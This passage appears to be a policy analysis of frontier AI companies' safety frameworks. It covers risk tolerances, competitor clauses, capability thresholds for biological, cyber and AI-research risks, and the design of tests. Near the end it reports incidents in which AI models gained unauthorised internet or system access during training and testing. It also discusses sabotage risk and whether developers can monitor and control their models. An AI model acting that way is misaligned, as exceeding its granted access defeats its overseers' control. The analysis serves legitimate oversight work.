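Expected deaths alone would not be a good tolerance either. A 1% annual chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-100,000 annual chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths a year. Many people would worry more about the larger disaster, because a society might never fully recover from it. A careful company would therefore state several pairs of severity and probability, and make the permitted probability fall faster than the death toll rises.

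The period matters because small probabilities add up. A constant risk of 1% a year becomes about 9.6% over ten years. A year is a sensible period for a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, since the company can withdraw it. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, copies may stay in use indefinitely, so the company would do better to consider the risk over the model's whole life.

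Whether we count one company's risk or all companies' combined risk can change the result just as much. If twelve companies each ran an independent 1% annual risk of causing such an event, the chance that at least one would cause it in a given year would be about 11%. Each company could keep its promise while the public faced a higher risk than any of them had agreed to.

None of the definitions in the table includes an acceptable probability. California's "foreseeable and material" and xAI's old "non-trivial" both exclude very remote risks, but readers could disagree about where either phrase sets the threshold. Google's "additional expected harm at severe scale" comes close to the right concept, since expected harm combines probability with severity, but its capability levels do not state how much expected harm would be too much.

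Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and criticised the use of words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They also found that no company published severity or probability scores for its risk scenarios. A described scenario also counts under their criteria, so the lack of numbers does not fully explain the low scores.

Newer documents mention probability more often. OpenAI reports in its compliance framework that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It considers "the scale and probability of harm" when deciding whether to accept the residual risk, and it will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it publishes neither the estimates nor the acceptable levels in that document, so readers cannot tell how much risk would prevent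 deployment.

xAI makes a similar promise in its June 2026 framework, in sentences nearly identical to OpenAI's from a month earlier. It undertakes to estimate probability and severity, to apply acceptance criteria to each risk and to the overall risk, and to review "the risk tiers" for each category. The framework does not set out any criteria or tiers. xAI has added a good deal of process since August 2025 and lost its only severity figure, so an outsider now knows less about what it would refuse to accept.

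xAI's December 2025 edition did contain two exact acceptance criteria, both for deploying a model. On an internal set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, the model had to answer fewer than one in 20. On MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under neutral questioning with its answers under pressure to lie, it had to be dishonest less than half the time. The June 2026 edition omits both.

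These criteria were precise, but xAI did not connect them to any amount of harm. Whether an answer rate of just under 5% is safe depends on which questions the model answers and how many times a user can try. If each rephrasing of a question had an independent 5% chance of success, a user who tried 20 would get an answer at least once about 64% of the time. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would have met the other criterion. A company can set a number like this at almost any level unless it has first decided how much harm it will accept.

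### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries do set numerical limits. European and American guidance for large passenger aircraft limits the probability of each system failure that would destroy the aircraft to around one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, so they set a target of one in ten million for all system failures combined. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the target equally among them.

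Nuclear regulators use similar benchmarks. For each reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses an annual probability of one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. In both industries, regulators decide how much risk they will accept overall and turn that into targets that engineers can apply to particular systems.

The obvious objection to copying them is that nobody knows the probabilities of unprecedented AI harms well. The aviation figure is based on millions of hours of flight. AI has no record of catastrophes to count, and a short period without one is weak evidence. Assuming a constant annual risk, three years without a catastrophe would rule out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 63% a year. Showing by direct observation that the risk was below one in 10,000 a year, with the same confidence, would take around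 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

When there are few accidents to learn from, engineers can estimate risk by testing components and modelling how failures combine. This is harder for AI misuse because the risk depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how skilled they are and how they will respond to safeguards. The models also change every few months. Meta notes that experts disagree considerably about how AI capabilities will develop and when, and xAI says it is difficult to predict the probability of particular loss-of-control scenarios. An estimate of one in 10,000 could therefore give a false impression of accuracy, and a company eager to release a model could adjust its assumptions until the estimate fell below the limit.

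This is a strong argument against treating a probability estimate as a pass mark, but a weaker one against stating a tolerance. How much risk people should have to accept is a question of values, and a company can answer it before anyone knows how risky a particular model is. The company has to state a standard before anyone can check whether it has met it, even though the uncertainty makes that hard to check.

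Some companies allow for uncertainty without calculating a probability. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Meta's reasons for placing a model in its highest risk category include novel catastrophic risks that it cannot adequately describe or bound. Both companies must still judge how much doubt warrants caution, because no test can rule out every danger.

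### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled because they state directly how much risk would be too much, but that they are harder to evaluate reliably.

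For example, suppose a company will accept at most a one-in-10,000 annual chance that its model causes a biological attack killing 1,000 people, and experts expect about 100 serious attempts a year by people with some technical training. To stay within that limit, the model can raise each attempt's chance of success by at most about one in a million. The company would ask biosecurity experts which abilities would raise the chance by that much and set its capability threshold just below them. Evaluators could then test for those abilities instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe each time.

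The same calculation can help set the safeguard threshold. If safeguards reliably denied the model's help to 99 of every 100 attackers, the company could accept about 100 times as much uplift for the few who got through. An ability that would be intolerable without safeguards might then be acceptable, and the company would know how effective the safeguards had to be.

The weakness is that the inputs are uncertain. If the number of attempts might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the permitted uplift per attempt varies by a factor of 100. The answer also depends on how well experts can judge very small chances of success. But a company that declares a threshold without this calculation has made the same kind of guesses, perhaps without noticing. Writing the guesses down lets a biosecurity specialist object that 100 attempts is too low, and lets the company move the threshold when the evidence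 changes.

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should play a supporting role in decisions for now. If the estimates become more reliable, they think risk thresholds should arguably influence decisions more directly. They also urge regulators to explore risk thresholds, because they think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to define them. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not the AI company's employees, customers or shareholders, and have no say in its framework.

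Since 2024, most companies have adopted capability thresholds but have not published the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. OpenAI's compliance framework comes closest to the proposal because it combines estimates of severity and probability with capability tiers. Until OpenAI publishes the acceptable level of risk, nobody outside the company can tell whether its tiers are set correctly.

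### Absolute and marginal standards

An absolute standard limits the total risk a model poses, while a marginal standard limits only the risk it adds to a baseline. The difference between them depends on the baseline, particularly on whether it includes other companies' AI models.

Meta's first policy, Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, used a demanding marginal test in which thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model would help the attacker just as much. The first company to release a model that enabled an attack would then cross the threshold, while a later company with an equally helpful model might not.

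Meta has since made the main test stricter. Under Version 2, a model reaches the high threshold if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not another model could do the same. Meta must then reduce the risk to that of a model in its "moderate or lower" category before release. Meta now uses the older phrase only in the critical category, for a deployed model that could uniquely enable a scenario and whose risk Meta cannot mitigate. "Substantially" in the high threshold is still open to interpretation.

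Version 2 also considers marginal risk, measured against a fixed baseline. Meta includes an outcome only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it in the way described using existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Several of its cyber scenarios compare the cost or time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. This kind of baseline does not shift when a rival releases a stronger model. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 has the same advantage.

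Google uses different baselines at different stages. For its misuse capability levels, it measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so other companies' models don't affect whether a Google model reaches a level. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, however, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A model can therefore reach a capability level and still be judged acceptable to release because it adds little to the risk from existing models.

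The case for marginal standards is that safeguards should prevent harm that would otherwise occur. If anyone can download an equally capable model without protections, an attacker will probably use that one. Strict filters on a second model would then inconvenience legitimate biologists and security researchers while preventing few attacks. Google similarly argues that some of its own safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. A cautious company that adopted such safeguards alone could also lose customers to less careful rivals without making anyone safer.

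The problem with this reasoning is that every company can use it at once. Suppose that releasing either of two similar models would raise the annual chance of a catastrophic attack from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and that releasing both would raise it no further. Once both are out, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not reduce the risk, even though together they have made the attack ten times as likely. Under a marginal standard applied to each company separately, neither is responsible for that increase.

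Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each new release raises the existing risk by a tenth, and every company considers that too little to matter, ten releases multiply the original risk by about 2.6. This growth is visible against a fixed baseline, but every release looks minor if each company compares it only with the risk that already exists after its competitors' latest releases.

An absolute standard uses a fixed baseline, which gradually becomes less informative about what one company can prevent and could require expensive protection for abilities that attackers already have. That seems a good reason to consider marginal effects when choosing safeguards, but not to stop counting the total risk, since the public is exposed to all the models together.

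### Clauses that respond to competitors

Some companies go further and allow themselves to lower their safeguards in response to a rival. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a press report from the day of the announcement, quotes the four conditions that OpenAI attached:

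- it would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed;
- it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it would keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The two policies are not fully comparable, because OpenAI also redefined its risk levels and now requires safeguards for models rated high. Still, the limit used to depend on how dangerous the model was, and it now depends partly on what other companies have released.

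Google's equivalent covers the security of model weights as well as release. Google recommends a security level for each critical capability level, but may judge a lower one adequate if it matches or exceeds the security that others apply to similar models, or if Google decides that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The second exception could permit a release that adds a great deal of risk if Google expects the benefits to be larger.

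OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Google's because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a competitor, while Google can just match a competitor's security. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge publicly when it uses the exception, which Google's clause does not. But staying ahead of a careless rival is not very demanding. Suppose OpenAI's filters stopped 99% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 90%. OpenAI could fall to 91% and remain more protective, even though nine times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. Preventing this would depend on OpenAI's promise not to add meaningfully to the overall risk, and OpenAI itself would decide what was meaningful.

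Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time. Each company could lower its standards to those of the least careful company with a comparable model, even if that company never signed a commitment or published a framework. Companies might also lower their standards because they misjudged a rival. It is difficult to know from outside how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to believe that the rival has lowered its standards.

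Competitor clauses have a legitimate use. If a dangerous model is already freely available, an expensive safeguard that no longer prevents attacks could take staff and money away from one that would. A company could make this exception much safer by keeping its original tolerance, publishing its estimates of both the total risk and the risk it adds, and restoring its safeguards if the rival improves or withdraws its model. It would then have to admit that the total risk had become intolerable, even if it could not reduce it alone.

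## Capability thresholds

Companies use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk because they can test those abilities before release, by giving the model a task and checking the result. Risk also depends on attackers and safeguards, which these tests can't measure.

OpenAI sets capability thresholds only in risk areas where it can find or build tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. It treats nuclear weapons as a topic for further research instead, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information. Thresholds therefore cover the areas where a company can measure ability, which may not be the areas with the most risk.

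### Types of threshold

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared thresholds based on training compute, risk, capability and outcomes.

Developers can easily measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and can estimate it before they start. But they also keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Version 3.4, includes an example in which compute triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that models improve as if compute had grown ninefold. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, an ability that needed a given amount of compute today would need 1/27 as much after three years, and a fixed compute threshold would soon miss it. OpenAI adds that reasoning techniques can now unlock new abilities with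 less training than before. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that compute is at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum thinks that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm but that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. It calls capability thresholds an effective compromise, and companies use them more than any other type. Its main reservation is that capability thresholds alone don't account for how people will use a model after release. For example, the ability to write software exploits is much less dangerous in a tool for a few vetted security testers than in a free public app.

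Meta uses outcome thresholds, which means it starts from a catastrophe and assesses whether a model could enable a scenario that leads to it. Evaluators still have to test the abilities that the scenario requires, so in practice this is mostly a way of choosing the right abilities to test.

Two newer ideas fall outside these types. The first is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, which depends partly on how people use a model. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic could cross it by giving an existing model more access, without any new training.

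OpenAI's leaders proposed the other idea in November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They want the first industry-wide threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as its models become more capable. Such a threshold would test the developer's control over the model, much as Meta's outcomes for loss of control do.

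### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and OpenAI calls High, covers helping people with little training make a known weapon. The higher level, CB-2 or Critical, covers new weapons. Google sets critical capability levels, at which it thinks a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards.

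| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Compared with | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (v3.4) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Nothing stated | The baseline and the amount of help |
| OpenAI High (Version 2) | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | The amount of help and how often novices must succeed |
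| Anthropic CB-2 (v3.4) | Replace a world-leading specialist, so that a well-funded team can develop and deploy a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | How often the team must succeed |
| OpenAI Critical (Version 2) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without a person | Nothing stated | How often the expert or model must succeed |
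| Google critical level (Version 3.1) | Provide uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A world without generative AI | How much extra harm is too much |

CB-1 is the hardest of Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels to apply because Anthropic sets no baseline for it. A science graduate already has textbooks, search engines and older AI models. Almost any model would help significantly compared with having none of these, but even a very strong one might add little compared with last year's best models. OpenAI avoids this problem by setting a 2021 baseline.

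Both companies also define the person receiving help loosely. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example of basic training. A microbiologist and a civil engineer would both fit, but the microbiologist would need much less help. OpenAI specifies a basic "relevant" technical background, which is a little narrower.

Anthropic defines CB-2 much more exactly, mostly in footnotes. The threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top international programmes. To build a weapon that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19, the team would otherwise need a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. Evaluators can now ask a fairly narrow question, whether such a team could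 manage without the specialist. They still need to know how often the team must succeed, since with a model's help it might do so once in two attempts or once in 50.

Google's wording comes closest to measuring risk, but what it describes is also the hardest for a tester to observe. Google must first judge for itself how an ability affects the number and success of attacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the lower tier of capability levels that Google added in April 2026 but criticises the company's continued reliance on internal judgement. The lower tier should give Google earlier warning, and Google DeepMind (2025) says that it already applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

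### Cyberattacks

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Google's threshold again refers to harm at severe scale. OpenAI has two levels, and a model can reach either in more than one way.

A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. A model with suitable tools reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

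OpenAI doesn't define "hardened", and "many" could mean five systems or 500, so the company had to interpret both words when it assessed Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

When OpenAI concluded in September that Astra had reached this threshold, it published several kinds of evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen some of these in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities. In expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands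 on the host computer. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the published account of the expert tests covers only one browser and one operating system, which a strict reader might not call "many" critical systems. OpenAI also gave no score below which it would have reached a different conclusion. Its framework allows this, because OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, but makes the final decision by "holistic judgment". The loose wording did no harm here, because OpenAI chose the cautious reading and strengthened its safeguards. A company in more of a hurry could have used the same wording to delay stronger safeguards until it had evidence from many more systems.

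### Automated AI research

The most exact thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research. One way a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is by causing a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must keep up this pace for several months.

Microsoft's threshold for novel weapons uses the phrase "meaningful uplift" without specifying a unit, an amount or a period for its evaluators to look at. By contrast, OpenAI gives a multiple, a baseline year and a rough period. In OpenAI's example, a generation takes four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

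| Threshold | Condition | Baseline | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineering assistant | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | How to measure the help |
| OpenAI Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generational improvement in a fifth of the time for several months | Progress in 2024 | What counts as superhuman, an equivalent generation and "several" |
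| Anthropic automated research | The model could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed largely because of automation | The rate Anthropic would expect, and the fastest sustained rate so far, without much help from AI | How to measure overall progress and automation's share of it |

OpenAI's test gives a late warning. If "several months" means three, the company will already have made about 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate by the time a model meets the test. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the test a lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", should give an earlier warning but is vague, with no numerical threshold.

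When Version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers noted that Anthropic's doubling test could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. Researchers could become twice as productive without doubling the pace of progress in capabilities, because research output does not necessarily rise in proportion to its inputs. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally amounts to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

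The rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models, so a single unusually good model can't change the baseline much. Anthropic must find it plausible that automation, rather than more staff or compute, caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

In July 2026, Anthropic ruled on a harder case, in which other sources of progress slow down and AI tools make up the difference. Overall progress stays constant, but it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue without accelerating. This choice is defensible if the worry is runaway improvement, but it means a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting this part of the test. Anthropic admits that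 the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's multiple is lower than OpenAI's, but the two measure different things against different baselines, so either company could reach its own threshold first. Google took another approach in Version 3.1 of its framework, merging its category for machine-learning research with the one for misalignment.

Companies can set numerical thresholds more easily here because they have records of how quickly they built their own models. They have no comparable record of failed and successful attempts to make biological weapons, which may partly explain why eight of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds.

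### Making a vague cyber threshold testable

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is an example of a threshold that could be made more precise. One of its conditions is that a model automates complete cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The figures below illustrate how to add precision, but a company would have to derive its own from the amount of harm it was willing to accept.

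The threshold condition needs to specify who is using the model. If the company worries most about people who could not carry out an attack themselves, the user in the test should be someone with no security training who tells the model what to achieve and gives no further help. If an expert corrected the model's mistakes, the result would be weaker evidence of what an amateur could do with it.

The threshold also needs a task that testers can mark as a success or a failure. For example, the model could start outside a simulated company network and try to gain full administrative control. Every machine would have current security updates, staff accounts would require a second login step, and monitoring software would look for intruders. These conditions would define "reasonably hardened". The company would use 20 networks that an outside organisation had built and kept secret, so that the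 model could not rely on a published solution.

The company next decides what success rate makes a model too dangerous. It might choose 20% rather than 50%, because attackers can try more than one target. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, someone who attacked ten similar networks would have about an 89% chance of breaking into at least one.

Any such rate depends on elicitation. OpenAI already promises to test a version of each model that almost never refuses a request, with the best tools available. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A precise threshold would list the techniques and set a budget, for example $5,000 of computing per attempt. Otherwise, a company could keep a model below the threshold by stopping each attempt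 early.

The number of attempts matters just as much. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on one of its practice networks in three runs out of ten. This 30% rate is above the 20% limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the true rate could easily be on either side.

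With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 40%, and the company could conclude that the model was over the limit. "30% success" would describe both this result and 3 successes in 10 runs. The company could not show with only ten runs that a model was under the limit, because even ten failures would leave open a true success rate of up to about 31%.

Three successes do show that the model can complete the attack. If a threshold requires only that a model "can" do something, a single genuine success might be enough to meet it. A company needs many runs to show that a model rarely succeeds, or to measure how reliably it does.

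Suppose the company decides on 200 attempts, ten on each network. To have 95% confidence that the true rate was below 20%, it could allow no more than 28 successes. It should also leave a safety margin, since people often find better ways to use a model after release. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If the company halved its limit to 10%, it could allow no more than 11 successes. The whole threshold might then read:

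> A model crosses the threshold if it gains full administrative control in at least 12 of 200 attempts on 20 secret simulated company networks with current security updates and active monitoring. The user has no security training and gives no help beyond stating the goal. Testers use the best available tools, a version of the model that does not refuse, and up to $5,000 of computing per attempt.

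Two groups of testers with access to the same networks should usually agree on whether a model has crossed this threshold, unless the model's true success rate is close to the limit. But the calculation treats all 200 attempts as independent, and ten attempts on one network will tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. Using more networks with fewer attempts on each would reduce this uncertainty. A simulation also lacks human defenders who might notice something odd and disconnect a machine.

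Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance and required a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold, but the company dropped both requirements in October 2024. It argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also said the science was too immature to predict the exact buffer. The company had already found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

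A company could partly answer this objection by treating its fixed test as one way to cross the threshold and letting its experts declare the threshold crossed on other evidence, so that new dangers could still trigger safeguards. The experts could not overrule a test result showing that a model had crossed the threshold. The company would sometimes have to apply safeguards to a model that didn't need them, and the 10% limit in the example could easily be too strict or too lenient. The size of the safety margin would be a guess, but a company with no margin would be assuming that its testers had found everything the model can do.

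### Measuring how much a model helps people

A cyber test can run hundreds of times on a computer, but measuring uplift in biology requires people, because a novice with good instructions may still ruin an experiment. The most direct method is a randomised trial, in which some novices use an AI model and others do the same laboratory work without it.

Hong and colleagues published such a trial, with 153 novices, in February 2026. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with access somewhat reducing novices' chance of success or more than doubling it.

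A company could use this result to justify either adding safeguards or doing nothing. The interval includes both 1, meaning no effect, and 2, meaning a doubling, so the company would do nothing if its rule were to wait until a trial had demonstrated uplift, but would have to add safeguards if its rule required them until a trial had ruled out a doubling. Most frameworks don't specify whether risk has to be demonstrated or ruled out. OpenAI would presumably take the cautious view, as it did with Astra.

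Larger trials would help, but they would need many more participants. If the estimate stayed at 1.4 and the uncertainty shrank in the usual way as the sample grew, the interval would exclude 1 at about 540 participants. Trials need even more people when success is rare. If 5% of unaided novices completed a whole project and a model raised this to 10%, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance.

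Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. The trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and developers had released stronger ones by the time the results came out. A null result for an old model is poor evidence about a new one, though a clear positive result would suggest that newer models help as much.

Companies therefore rely mostly on quicker substitutes. OpenAI's tests of biological risk cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. When OpenAI needs more evidence, it may use expert testers or laboratory studies. The question-and-answer tests measure whether a model can provide useful information. The threshold, however, depends on whether a novice could use that information to make a weapon, so a company has to judge how closely the test results relate to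 what a novice could do.

A more precise threshold would specify both an amount of uplift and the substitute test that a company will use between trials. For example, a company might treat a model as dangerous if it could not rule out that the model doubled novices' success on a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks. Until it had run a trial on a new model, the company would check whether the model's advice on those tasks was as good as that of experienced biologists. If this comparison proved to be a poor guide, a later trial could reveal that, and the company could then replace the comparison.

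### Tests that wear out before thresholds do

The test behind a threshold may become useless within months, even though the threshold's wording can stay the same for years. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives an example from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Another rise of that size would have taken the next model to the maximum. Less than a year later, Astra reached the maximum on a different test, ExploitBench.

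A low score on a hard, well-run test is useful evidence that a model lacks an ability. But once models score close to 100%, the test can no longer distinguish one that is just good enough from one that is far better. This is a particular problem for a company with two capability levels, since a model at High and a model at Critical might both get full marks.

METR ran into the same limit with its time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. A time horizon has no maximum, so it seems less likely than a percentage to stop being useful as models improve, but METR still needs tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A company that had set an exact threshold of 40 hours would have had no reliable way to check whether a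 model had reached it.

Longer tasks take a lot of work to create, since someone has to design each one and a skilled person may need days to complete it. Companies can replace a test that is no longer useful, as OpenAI did when it built its own set of 20 recent vulnerabilities. But the new test can be harder or easier than the old one, and a company that chooses it after seeing a model's results could pick one that produces the result it wants.

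A framework could reduce this risk by setting a rule for replacing tests in advance. For instance, once a model scored above 80% on a test, the company would treat the ability as present until a harder test showed otherwise. It would also run both tests on several older models so outsiders could compare the scores. OpenAI took a step in this direction in December 2025, when it said it was planning and evaluating as if every new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

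Anthropic also ran out of convincing tests for whether a model can automate research. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it said ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that it would not rely on those judgements alone.

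### When companies move or delete a threshold

Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic replaced its whole policy. The current version has no threshold for automating entry-level research. The threshold for automated research is now much higher, requiring either a model that could replace the entire research staff or a dramatic acceleration in progress. Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI with extensive access, which covers some of the same worries about sabotage. It has suggested that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research may be sensible.

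Anthropic had made a similar change in 2024. Its original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt on its own. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" for further testing. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat.

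Starting with thresholds that can be revised seems reasonable, since a company that never moved a threshold would be stuck with its earliest guesses. But a company can also revise a threshold to avoid an inconvenient result. The two look similar from outside because in both cases the company raises the threshold as its models approach it.

xAI's removal of its draft thresholds, a month after Grok 4 had exceeded the ones for cyber ability, is more worrying. The order of events does not prove that xAI deleted the thresholds because of Grok 4. The company might have decided that the tests were poor measures of danger, and a draft is not yet a commitment. But if xAI had kept the draft's thresholds, it would have adopted a framework that its newest model already exceeded.

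Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders struggle to distinguish a justified revision from a weaker commitment unless a company publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic publishes one, which lets readers follow the disputes over its research threshold. A log would be more useful if it also recorded how the company's current models scored against the old and new thresholds. Such a log from xAI would have shown Grok 4's cyber results next to the thresholds the company was about to remove.

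## Conditions before and during training

A model has usually existed for months by the time a company releases it. Developers save copies of its parameters, called checkpoints, throughout training, and someone who stole a late checkpoint would have nearly the finished model. A model can also do damage without being stolen, because developers now let models run code and use tools during training and testing. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The model was still in training, so rules that apply only at release could not have prevented the incident.

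Testing may be the least protected stage. Testers often switch off the safeguards that would block dangerous requests from the public, so that they can find out what a model can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while deliberately run without cyber safeguards. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during an evaluation of agents running without them.

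A final check before release can also miss misalignment. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not detect misalignment as severe as its incidents revealed. Yet some documents focus on released models. The risk process in OpenAI's compliance framework, for example, covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only "in some cases".

A framework could take effect earlier by requiring a forecast of the model's abilities, limits on its training data, security measures before training starts, tests at set points during training, and a condition that must be met for training to continue.

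### Forecasts of ability

Secure computing clusters take months to build, so a company has to prepare for the model it expects to have at the end of a training run. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for informal forecasts of how much further training and better elicitation would raise test results before the next full round of tests. In December 2025, OpenAI decided to plan as if every new model could reach the company's High level in cybersecurity, which was also a forecast, though a crude one.

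OpenAI's Astra model shows what can happen without a good forecast. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level after evaluations from the previous few days. Staff were already working with the model by then. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of jobs were still waiting to move to the more secure systems. With a good forecast, it could have moved those jobs beforehand.

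A precise rule would require the company to record, before each training run, the probability that the finished model will cross each capability threshold. Whenever that probability exceeds 10%, the company might have to meet the matching safeguard threshold in advance. Outsiders could eventually check the forecasts. If a company gave each of 20 crossings a 10% chance, about two would be expected to happen. If eight happened, its forecasts would have been far too low.

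### Limits on training data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A developer can remove dangerous material from that text, such as detailed accounts of how to make a pathogen more transmissible. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists work on such filtering from August 2025. Filtering helps because someone who has the model's parameters, such as a thief, can train it to stop refusing requests but cannot recover knowledge it never acquired. However, the removed material may also be useful to ordinary biologists, and an attacker could give the model the missing documents later.

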